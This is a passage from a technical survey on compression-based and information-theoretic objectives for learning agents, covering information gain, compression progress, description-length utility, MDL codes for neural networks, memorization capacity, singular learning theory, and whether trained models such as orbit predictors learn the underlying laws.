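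Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 11% of the time. The first toss gives an expected 0.89 bits of surprise but only 0.14 bits of information about which coin it is. The expected information from all tosses can't exceed one bit, because one bit is enough to identify the coin. If it is the 11% coin, each toss still gives half a bit of surprise on average, even after the agent has identified it.

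*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a test in a small grid world where agents started next to a tile that emitted random percepts. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

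The agent is indifferent to the bets on the coin, as it is to static. Once it knows the coin's bias, the result of toss 317 changes none of its weights and so has no value to it. The hidden tosses don't matter to it either, because no percept can shift weight between the bias program and the room program. The agent therefore has no reason to press the button for the hidden tosses or to leave it alone.

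### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal is to reward improvements in the agent's compression of everything it has observed. Let D be all the data so far, including the newest, and let L(D, M) = |M| + log 1/P_M(D) be the length of a two-part code with model M. When the agent replaces an old model with a new one, it earns

L(D, M_old) − L(D, M_new)

An agent might first describe the coin log as any string of 1,000 bits, and then notice that it has 110 ones. This shortens its code from about 1,018 bits to 523, so it gets a reward of 495 bits. It can't get that reward again from the same log. A frame of static adds 1,000 bits to both the old and new code lengths, so it adds nothing to the reward.

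Unlike information gain, this measure penalizes longer models. It also rewards learning from any source. An agent with a computer could run programs at random and look for patterns in their output. It would have no reason to prefer patterns in the outside world unless they offered faster progress.

### Predicting future progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that all these measures apply only after the agent has done the learning. An agent deciding what to study next needs to know how much progress is still to come, and they ask when past progress can predict it.

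They join the agent's compressed record and a new object into one string x of length n, and suppose the agent has followed the structure function of x up to complexity t. The function last dropped steeply at complexity m, where the two-part code had length k. Since then, each bit added to the model has removed only one bit of noise. They call t − m the stagnation length.

The chance of another drop follows from counting strings. About 2^(k−m) strings have a curve with its last drop at m and final length k, because they differ only in k − m bits of noise. If there is another drop, it comes at t or later and leads to a total below k, which leaves room for only about 2^(k−t) strings. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, then

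P(another drop) = 2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

The chance halves with each further bit of stagnation. It hardly depends on the size and number of earlier drops, although many practical methods rely on the size of the latest improvement.

Under the universal prior, the chance of another drop falls at the same exponential rate, but a drop is more likely and its expected saving is larger. Fewer strings have shorter final descriptions, but each of those strings gets more weight. The two effects cancel, so every final length between t and k is about equally likely. With k = 1,000 and t = 300, another drop is about 700 times as likely as it is when all strings are equally likely, and the expected saving if it happens is about 350 bits instead of 2.

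This comparison is less secure than the exponential rule. An O(log n) error in the exponent allows a multiplicative error of some power of n, which can easily exceed 700, so the comparison is reliable only if the errors under the two priors mostly cancel. The rule also can't rank the most promising objects, those whose last drops were all within a few multiples of log n bits.

The steps of the structure function also correspond to busy-beaver running times, which no real agent could wait for. Under a prior that penalizes running time, the predicted chance of another drop is practically zero. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea with ordinary running times. They ran every program up to a certain size in three simple computing systems, for at most 100,000 steps each:

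| System | Programs | Number run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems, which rewrite strings of letters | Rules with a combined length of up to 13 | About 120 million |
| Rule 110, a cellular automaton, on 512 cells | Starting patterns of up to 25 bits | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck, a minimal programming language | Up to 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

For each output that several programs produced, they recorded how the length of the shortest known program fell as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell toward zero as the time since the last improvement grew, and it was highest under the universal prior. The penalty for running time made less difference than it does in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

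These outputs come from tiny programs and may not resemble anything an agent would study. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that in the study of weather or living things, where each discovery exposes new puzzles, a long record of progress is more predictive than the latest step. But they don't have a prior that captures this.

### Utility as description length

An agent can also shorten a description by keeping the code fixed and changing the world. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth (2021) argues that every agent that maximizes expected utility does this.

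Let X be the state of the world, and let M₁(θ) be the distribution of X if the agent chooses θ. Pick any positive number α and use the utility function u to define a second model:

P(X | M₂) = 2^(α·u(X)) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^(α·u) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best code for M₂ describes state X in −log P(X | M₂) = log Z − α·u(X) bits. Averaging over the states that the agent's choice might produce gives

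expected description length = log Z − α · E[u(X) | M₁(θ)]

Since log Z and α don't depend on θ, the choice with the highest expected utility has the shortest expected description. This expected length equals the entropy of M₁(θ) plus KL(M₁(θ) ‖ M₂), so an agent can reduce it by making the world more predictable or more like M₂.

Suppose someone has bet on heads at toss 317. Let u be 1 if that toss is heads and 0 if it is tails, with α = 1. M₂ then makes each log with heads at that toss twice as probable as each log with tails, so describing a log with heads takes one bit less, about 999.6 bits instead of 1,000.6. The toss is noise in every sensible model of the log, but M₂ represents what the bettor wants and doesn't have to be a sensible model of anything.

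Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that code lengths can't go below zero, while many utility functions have no upper limit. If each extra paperclip makes the world better, each must shorten the world's code. Another commenter noted that whole-number code lengths soon run out. If a world with one paperclip takes 50 bits to describe, at most 50 more paperclips can each shorten the description.

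Wentworth replied by taking a limit. Suppose the number of paperclips X is below some cap n, and u(X) = X. With α = 1, Z is 2^n − 1, so a world with X paperclips takes about n − X bits. As n grows, the description of any given world grows without limit, but each extra paperclip still shortens it by one bit. Wentworth therefore leaves out Z and measures lengths relative to a reference point that moves with n.

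This preserves the ranking of outcomes but no longer defines a code. If Z is infinite, M₂ isn't a probability distribution, and a relative length of −X bits is just the utility with its sign reversed. Z can be infinite even when utility is bounded, for example when an agent is equally happy with infinitely many states. The literal claim therefore holds for finite worlds, but it holds for infinite worlds only if finitely many states exceed any given level of utility.

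Even where the claim holds, it doesn't constrain what an agent wants. Every utility function with a finite Z gives a model M₂, and every model that gives all states positive probability gives a utility function, log P(X | M₂). One commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, which makes the wall more complex. Wentworth answered that M₂ can assign longer codes to smooth walls than to walls with cubbyholes. Another commenter imagined liking a randomly chosen three quarters of all 100-bit states. Ensuring that the state is one of these shortens its description only from 100 bits to 99.58, and no short program could describe such a preference.

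Wentworth considers the small saving informative because it shows that this person is easy to satisfy. The commenter replied that putting ten rocks in the top row of a wall saves as many bits as putting them in the bottom row but takes more work. Wentworth would account for the extra work by having the description include the other uses of the energy.

The claim would be more restrictive if M₂ had to be simple. A two-part code includes the length of the model, but Wentworth's description length does not, so this objective rewards structure only if the utility function already does.

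### Regulation as compression

A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady, which makes the temperature log easier to compress. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Critics have objected to their definitions and their proof. Information theory gives more precise versions of the claim.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Let X be the initial state, A the action and Y the final state. Then

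H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any policy could achieve without observing X. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the sound. Noise-canceling headphones listen to the sound and produce its inverse, and any reduction beyond B requires at least as many bits of information about X.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for a similar result about individual strings. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed time and produce a log x. With the regulator switched off, the world produces a log y. The gap Δ = K(y) − K(x) measures how much the regulator simplifies the log, and M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) is the information the two programs share. Ruffini proves that, for some constant C,

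P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

The universal prior gives the pair a weight of about 2^(−K(W, R)) and x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so the pair's probability given x is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). W alone is enough to compute y, so K(W) is at least K(y), up to a constant. By the definition of M(W:R), the exponent is then at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R). Ruffini then drops K(R), which only loosens the bound.

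Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that W and R share little information. This doesn't follow once we include the dropped term. The shared information can't exceed K(R), apart from small errors, so the full exponent is never much above −Δ, even for a regulator that contains a detailed model of the world. A large gap therefore penalizes every pair, however much information W and R share.

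For example, suppose a world plays a million bits of stored noise unless someone presses a mute button. A regulator that always presses it has a program of a few bits, so it can share only a few bits with the world, yet the gap is about a million bits. The pair's total description is barely longer than the noise, so few pairs that fit both logs can be much more probable than this one. Touchette and Lloyd allow for regulators like this with the term B, but Ruffini compares R only with a regulator that does nothing. The result therefore shows only that, if the lengths of W and R are fixed, pairs that share more information are more probable.

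Ruffini also shows that log m(x)/m(y) equals Δ up to a constant, where m is the universal prior, and infers that a regulator behaves as if it were minimizing K(x). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), the journal version, describes this as a way to represent the behavior and doesn't claim that the regulator computes K. Even a simple on/off thermostat's behavior can be represented this way.

Minimizing K(x) would be an inadequate goal because a room held at exactly 40°C produces as simple a log as one held at 20°C, and so does a disconnected thermometer. Ruffini suggests compressing the error relative to a task, but a constant nonzero error is also easy to compress, so the designer would still have to specify that the error should be zero.

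### Logical depth relative to human history

*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* proposes using logical depth, the time needed to compute a string from a near-shortest program, to keep an extremely powerful machine from destroying humanity. The machine would maximize D(u/h)/D(u), where u describes the universe at some future time, h describes humanity now, D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is the depth of u for a computer that already has h.

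This ratio is highest when human history gives no help in computing the future, which is the reverse of what the author wanted. After criticism, the author replaced it in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* with

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

This is the computing time that knowing h saves. A future in which human culture continues for thousands of years scores higher than an equally deep future in which self-replicating machines have erased everything human, because h is a useful starting point for computing the first but saves almost no time in computing the second.

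But other futures score just as well. One commenter suggested that the machine would apply key-stretching to h, scrambling it repeatedly, as security software does with passwords to slow down guessing. Computing the result would require h but none of its interesting features. The author wasn't convinced and asked for an argument.

In the comments on the first proposal, the author estimates that D(u/h) is, roughly, greater than D(u) − D(h). If so, g(u) can't exceed D(h), the depth of humanity today, and the objective gives no credit for anything humanity achieves later. If there is no shortcut for the scrambling, a scrambled version of h comes close to this maximum, because knowing h saves the time needed to compute h. An unchanged archive of h does too. In the comments on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, the author considers freezing humanity and filling the universe with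 fractal machines, and estimates D(u/h) at about D(u) − D(h), so this future also scores close to the maximum.

Other commenters asked whether the objective would rank a future higher because someone in it doesn't stub a toe, and whether it might reward suffering if pain made people think harder. The author answered the first question by saying that the aim was only to preserve human existence. Another objection was that the proposal depends almost entirely on h, since designers who could specify h could tell the machine to preserve it directly. The author thought it easier to describe everything that might matter about humanity than to decide what is essential, but a machine told to preserve h could use the same description.

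### A goal or a guide to exploration

Rewards for information and compression progress avoid the problem of the static screen, but they are a poor choice for an agent's only objective. An agent that values only information has no reason to protect people once it can predict them, and it might break something valuable to learn how it works. People value understanding, so an objective could include it alongside other things, but the designer would still have to specify the other things.

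Information gain has a clearer role as a guide to exploration, because another objective determines what the agent does with its knowledge. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp, an agent that normally maximizes reward but explores for a while when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls over time, and the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, which they note is not true of AIXI in general. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) explores with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, so it explores less as there is less to learn.

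A comment on Wentworth's post describes a similar combination in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston's measure for choosing actions has one term for expected information gain, which directs learning, and another for preferences. The preference term has the same form as Wentworth's description length and can represent any preference.

Information gain is hard to use in large learned models. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that estimating it requires a probability distribution over possible environments, which researchers usually represent with Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks. These methods require a lot of computation and scale poorly to visual tasks such as Atari games and robotics.

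## Whether trained compressors separate structure from noise

Most of the quantities discussed so far depend on Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which no program can compute. To apply them to real data, researchers replace K(x) with the length of a code that a computer can find, such as a compressed file. This length may be much greater than K(x).

### Removing noise with an ordinary compressor

The most direct attempt is de Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. One of their test objects was a 64 by 64 pixel black-and-white picture of a cross, with 377 pixels inverted at random. Each of their models consists of a cleaner picture y and a number d, which together stand for the set of all pictures that differ from y in exactly d pixels. The model part takes up the compressed size of y plus a few bits for d, and the noise part specifies which pixels differ.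 They wrote their own compressor, similar to the program bzip2. To find the best y at each compressed size, they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate pictures and repeatedly alters and recombines them.

The model with the shortest total code differed from the original cross in 3 pixels. A simple filter, which changes a pixel's color if at least five of its eight neighbors have the other color, left 40 errors. The recovered cross takes about 260 bits and the inverted pixels about 1,810, so the two-part code has roughly 2,080 bits, compared with 3,179 bits when the noisy picture was compressed directly.

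In theory these two totals should be about equal, just as the single-element set {x} ties with the sensible model of the coin log. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute the gap to their compressor, which needs 2,736 bits for the pattern of inverted pixels alone. This inefficiency is useful because it lengthens the total code for models that copy noise into the model part, so the total has a clear minimum at the sensible model.

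Choosing the model with the shortest total code can also put structure into the noise part. For a noisy grayscale picture of a mouse, the model chosen this way was simpler than the best cleaned-up picture among the candidates, and it lost some of the original's light and dark patches.

The last test object was a 733-character passage by Oscar Wilde with 68 random typing errors. The compressor had the rest of the novel's first two chapters as background. The best model corrected 26 of the errors, left 20 unchanged, turned 22 into different errors and added 4 new ones. For example, "learned" had become "JeaFned", and the model changed it to "yearned". That is an English word and close to the corrupted one, so a general-purpose compressor has little basis for rejecting it.

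De Rooij and Vitányi chose objects with regularities that their compressor could detect. They wouldn't expect the method to work on the digits of π, which a short program can generate but no ordinary compressor can compress. The search also took up to several weeks for objects with a compressed size of 20,000 bits.

### When a shorter code is a worse model

A search of this kind usually has to stop before it reaches the best model. Each model it finds has a shorter two-part code than the last, so one might expect each to fit the data better too. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, show that this isn't so. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of choosing the model with the shortest total code.)

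In one of their examples, the data are the first half, in alphabetical order, of all n-bit strings with an even number of ones. For n = 10, these are the 256 even strings that begin with a zero. The models are finite automata, simple machines that read a string bit by bit and then accept or reject it. The search starts with an automaton that has a separate branch for each of the 256 strings. Writing it down takes more than 10,000 bits, but it accepts only those strings, so it fits the data perfectly and leaves no noise.

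The search then finds a two-state automaton that accepts every string with an even number of ones. Describing the automaton takes about ten bits, and picking out the 256 data strings from the 512 it accepts takes about 507 more. The total falls to about 520 bits, but the randomness deficiency rises from about 0 to about 500, because a typical sample of the accepted strings would include many that begin with a one and the data include none. If the data were a random half of the accepted strings, the same step would shorten the code without worsening the fit.

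The paper's other example, about a single string, can't occur as stated because a segment of n/3 bits would have a complexity of 4n/9. The automata are enough to prove the point without this example.

Adriaans and Vitányi also give a condition under which a step is safe. If the old model M has a description p, the new model fits better when its two-part code is shorter than the old one by more than |p| − K(M), plus a small logarithmic term. Here |p| − K(M) is the waste in the old description. In the example, a few words describe the 256 strings completely, so nearly all of the 10,000 bits were waste, and the search only removed waste. When Vereshchagin and Vitányi guaranteed earlier that each sizeable saving improves the fit, they assumed that every model already had its shortest description.

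K(M) is uncomputable, so nobody can check the condition in general. For a neural network stored as billions of numbers, most of the file could be waste. The guarantee for the end of the search still holds, because the model with the shortest possible code has nearly the best fit.

### Three ways to count a network's bits

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each and predicts the tosses in the coin log. Its prediction for every toss is the value of its first weight, and the other 999 weights have no effect. Training sets the first weight to about 0.11. There are three common ways to measure how well this network compresses the log.

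The first is to store the weights and then encode the log with the network's probabilities. This is an ordinary two-part code.

A variational code describes the weights only as precisely as necessary. The sender draws them from a distribution β and encodes them with a prior α that the receiver also has. After decoding the log, the receiver can work out β and recover the random bits that the sender used for the draw, so those bits don't count toward the code length. The net code length of the weights is KL(β ‖ α). For the 999 useless weights, β can equal α, so they add no length. If α makes all values of the first weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, narrowing it to about 0.11 ± 0.01 takes about 5 bits.

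The prequential code, used earlier to estimate epiplexity, never sends the weights. If training sets the first weight to (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) after each toss, the log takes about 505 bits. Encoding the same log with the final network would take 500 bits, so the difference of about 5 bits is attributed to the model.

| Code for the coin log | Model part (bits) | Noise part (bits) | Total (bits) |
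|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stored weights | 32,000 | 500 | 32,500 |
| Variational | about 5 | about 500 | about 505 |
| Prequential | about 5 | 500 | about 505 |

By the first method, the network is far worse than having no model. By the other two, it halves the length of the log.

The choice of code has also changed conclusions about real networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) found that variational codes compressed the data only with networks that predicted worse, which suggested that the networks with the best predictions can't compress. With prequential codes, they found that deep networks compress well even with many parameters.

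Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, reported results with and without counting the stored weights. *Nacrith* (2026) quotes their figure for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla compressed the text to 0.664 bits per byte, or 83 megabytes in total. At 16 bits per parameter, however, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the full two-part code is about 140 times as long as the original text.

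The ordinary compressor xz needs 1.99 bits per byte for the first tenth of this file, according to *StateSMix* (2026). If both rates held for other text, Chinchilla would have to compress roughly 850 gigabytes before the space it saved relative to xz equaled the size of its weights. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) says that, strictly speaking, the bits of the parameters should count, but it assumes that the pretrained models it compares are already available.

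Programs that adapt to a file while compressing it avoid most of this overhead. On the same first tenth of the file, *StateSMix* lists 1.27 bits per byte for PAQ8px and 1.17 for CMIX, which combines thousands of small predictors with a neural network. *Diffuse to Compress* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that small pretrained networks can also beat standard compressors even when the networks' size is counted, but that they do poorly on kinds of data missing from their training.

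All these codes reproduce the text exactly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) drops this requirement. It assumes in advance that wording is noise, so the wording of a chatbot's answer can change as long as the content stays useful. One of its methods, which exchanges questions and answers, sometimes needs fewer than 10 bits per answer.

### Measuring the model part during training

The prequential estimate of epiplexity subtracts the code length under the final network from the prequential code length. A prequential code doesn't encode the weights separately, so it isn't obvious that this difference measures anything about the model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate the same difference for the training labels and call it the regret. They prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least the expected description length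 of the trained weights. The code for the weights gives short descriptions to weights that training often produces when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary.

The condition is that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign to them from the inputs and weights alone. It fails if the network fits poorly, or if the network memorizes so strongly that its weights reveal nearly all the labels. Nobody can check this condition directly for a large network.

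Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, varying depth, batch size and other settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with only 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Results were similar for 99 networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, except that three networks that had barely learned anything had negative regret.

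The high correlation is less surprising given that the regret is already close to a sum of gaps between test and training loss over the course of training. The prequential code length adds up losses on images the network hasn't trained on yet, and the amount subtracted from it is a training loss. The theorem is the more important result, because it gives the subtraction a definite meaning. But a large regret can come from learning regularities or from memorizing labels, and the total doesn't distinguish them.

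### Memorized bits and general knowledge

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate structure from noise in *How much do language models memorize?* They first trained small language models on random sequences, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The number of bits a model has memorized is the total bits in the dataset minus the dataset's code length under the trained model.

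As the dataset grew, this number rose and then leveled off. Morris and colleagues took the maximum as the model's capacity. In models with up to 8 layers, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage increased capacity by only about 9%. One model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, although its 16-bit weights took up 110 million bits.

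These figures are lower bounds, because a network might store more with a better training method. They also depend on the type of network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured capacity on random data in a similar way and found 0.78 bits per parameter for its family of transformers.

For real text, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model p with a reference model p_ref, which has learned from much more data. The number of bits memorized about a passage x is

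log 1/p_ref(x) − log 1/max(p(x), p_ref(x))

If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the trained model needs 120 bits instead, the memorized amount is zero. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem needn't count as memorized, because the reference model can predict it too.

With small datasets, the models memorized much of the text. Once the dataset contained more bits than the model could hold, the models memorized less of each passage and performed better on new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by storing what passages have in common. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

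This is the closest counterpart in trained networks to the split between a model part and a noise part, but it depends on the reference model. A true fact that appears in a single document counts as memorized unless the reference model also predicts it. An average document in a large training set is much like toss 317. Morris and colleagues' fitted law implies that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a loss-based test can't detect whether such a document was in the training data.

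### Scaling laws and the structure function

Scaling laws resemble the structure function, since a network's size corresponds to the model part and its loss to the noise part. Pan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) that the structure function is a lower bound for the scaling curves of all possible language models. They expect small models to learn grammar, which appears in every sentence, and larger models to add common facts, then rarer ones.

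The bound is correct but probably far too low to explain the curves. As with the old recording, the structure function of a realistic text should drop almost at once, with every particular fact in the noise part. But a language model needs those facts in its weights, because it has to predict new text without access to the training text.

Pan and colleagues' theorems don't depend on the structure function, because they assume a specific source of text. In one of them, the i-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to i^(−s) for some s > 1, and the model can store C bits. Each bit stored about a fact reduces the loss on that fact by a constant factor or more. The best strategy is to spend the bits on the most common facts, and there is room for a number of facts proportional to C. Adding up the losses on the facts that don't fit gives

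lowest possible excess loss ∝ C^(1 − s)

For s = 2, doubling the capacity halves the excess loss. In another theorem, also with s = 2, training on 100 times as many sentences lowers the bound by a factor of about 100 for grammar but only about 10 for facts.

Pan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data about individuals who appeared with different frequencies. Small models learned only the most frequent individuals. Each model had a threshold frequency below which it gave wrong answers, even about individuals that appeared many times in its training data. When all individuals were equally frequent, the loss stayed nearly flat as model size increased and then dropped sharply at a critical size, instead of following a power law.

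For an agent with a model like this, whether its objective can refer to a particular person depends on how often that person appears in the data and how large the network is. How much the designer cares about the person makes no difference unless they change the training data or the training objective.

### Training for the shortest description

Researchers could also train a network to minimize description length directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers have description-length objectives that are optimal in the limit. As the network's time and memory limits increase, the length of the shortest code under such an objective comes within a constant of the length of the best possible two-part code, and that constant is the same for all data.

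The proof turns a transformer into an interpreter. Most of its weights are fixed so that it simulates a universal machine, and a sequence of learned inputs contains the program. Under the prior, each bit of program adds one bit to the code length, so a network's code is about as long as the shortest program for the function it computes. Shaw and colleagues then prove the same guarantee for a more practical variational code. Its prior is a mixture of bell curves shared by groups of weights, which gives shorter codes to networks whose weights cluster around a few values.

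They tested this code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. One network started from random weights, and another from a solution they had built with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Model part (bits) | Noise part (bits) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
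| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranks the networks correctly, because the one that generalizes has by far the shortest code. But ordinary training from random weights ends at a code more than 3,000 times as long. Shaw and colleagues found a likely cause in a simpler task. The prior collapsed early to a single broad curve, which removed the reward for clustering. The optimality guarantee applies only to the shortest code, not to the networks that training finds.

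The guarantee also covers only the total length, which, as with the coin log, doesn't determine the split between model and noise.

### Singular learning theory

In the coin network, 999 of the 1,000 weights could take any value without changing the predictions. Real networks have less obvious redundancy of this kind, and singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures it. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

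V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A low λ means a relatively large region of weights works almost equally well, so specifying a point in that region takes fewer bits.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to build a two-part code. Specifying weights to within a loss of ε takes about λ · log(1/ε) bits. A coarser description saves bits in the model part but adds about nε to the noise part for n data points. The best compromise is an ε of about 1/n, which gives a model part of

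λ log n

up to smaller terms. If every one of d weights matters independently, λ is d/2. In the coin network only one weight matters, so λ is 1/2. With 1,000 tosses, the model part is then about 5 bits, the same as in the variational code, whereas counting all 1,000 weights would give about 5,000.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each weight to a limited number of levels and recorded the fewest levels they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels, and the relation was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

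This supports λ as a measure of compressibility, but the match with the theory is loose. The formula predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels grows in proportion to λ, whereas the observed linear relationship is between λ and the number of levels itself. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large for a theory about very small ε. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings.

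### Why learning can favor a less accurate model

The learning coefficient also explains how Bayesian learning can favor a simpler model that predicts slightly worse. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over all weight settings and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability it gives the data. Consider a group of similar settings whose best member has a loss of L bits per example. The settings that do about as well on n examples are those within about 1/n of L, and they have a volume of about n^(−λ). The posterior probability of the group is therefore proportional to about 2^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

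nL + λ log n

and the group with the lowest value dominates.

Suppose an accurate solution saves 0.01 bits per example compared with a simple one, but its λ is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, its accuracy saves 10 bits and its higher λ adds about 100, so the simple solution is about 2^90 times as probable. With 100,000 examples, its accuracy saves 1,000 bits and its higher λ adds about 166, so the accurate solution is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 13,700 examples.

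This resembles choosing a point on the structure function, since both trade a model's complexity against its fit. The structure function gives the best noise part for every complexity bound but doesn't select a bound, whereas Bayesian learning selects one by minimizing the sum of the two parts. Minimizing the sum rules out simple models that miss worthwhile regularities, where the curve is well above the sufficiency line. It favors a simpler model over the accurate one only while the accurate one adds more bits to the model part than it saves in the noise part.

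Complexity also means something different in the two theories. K(A) hardly depends on the programming language, but the learning coefficient λ depends on how an architecture represents a function. Two architectures can represent the same function with different λ, and the difference in code length grows with log n.

The argument is about an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent from one starting point. The parity experiment shows that training can end up far from a much simpler solution that fits the data equally well. Where the argument does apply, an agent's model may ignore a distinction for a long time because it improves predictions too little, then adopt it after more data. Until then, an objective that depends on the distinction has nothing in the model to refer to.

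### Which properties carry over

Total code length still limits the randomness deficiency for every code that a program can decode, but the limit is useful only if the code is short. For Chinchilla with its stored weights, the limit is about 140 times the length of the data, which is too large to rule anything out.

At least in these experiments, the models also picked up structure in the expected order, starting with whatever shortened the code most. As de Rooij and Vitányi allowed more bits for the clean picture of the mouse, the model first showed light and dark areas, then the oval body, and then the eyes and paws. Pan and colleagues' networks learned common facts before rare ones.

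Independence from the choice of language doesn't usefully carry over to real compressors, because the supposedly negligible constant can be larger than everything else. De Rooij and Vitányi's first rough pictures of the mouse consisted of rectangles, probably because their compressor handles rectangles better than ovals. Shaw and colleagues also warn that their constant becomes negligible only for sufficiently complex datasets.

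As in the theory, failing to compress something doesn't prove that it is noise. What a practical compressor leaves over may be random, too rare to be worth storing, or regular in a way that the compressor can't express. A coin toss, a fact mentioned once, and the digits of π can all end up being treated as noise.

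## What learned world models keep and discard, and the goals this allows

Code lengths measure how much a network has learned, but an objective has to refer to particular things, such as forces, gliders or people. A network can predict accurately without representing these things. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits, long before Newton's law of gravity explained those ellipses.

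### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens. On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

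Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their later motion. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of those quantities as the correct output, and then examined how it extrapolated to other orbits. A network that had organized its knowledge around these quantities should give similar outputs for orbits where they are similar. This network often gave similar outputs when the quantities were very different, and different outputs when they were very similar.

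They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it didn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

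When networks trained on the board game Othello were fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Networks whose extrapolations followed the true board less closely did worse on new tasks, such as judging which color had more pieces.

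### Disputes over the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to the tokens. With 7,000 separate tokens per coordinate, the network starts with no information about which positions are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token's representation had an R² of only 0.86. A network can't reliably calculate a force that depends on distance when it represents positions this inaccurately.

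Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simplified orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

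The network with the longer view made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise, but it represented force less precisely. Every sun in this dataset has the same mass, so a planet's position alone determines the force on it. Both networks receive the position, but they differ in which quantities a simple readout can find.

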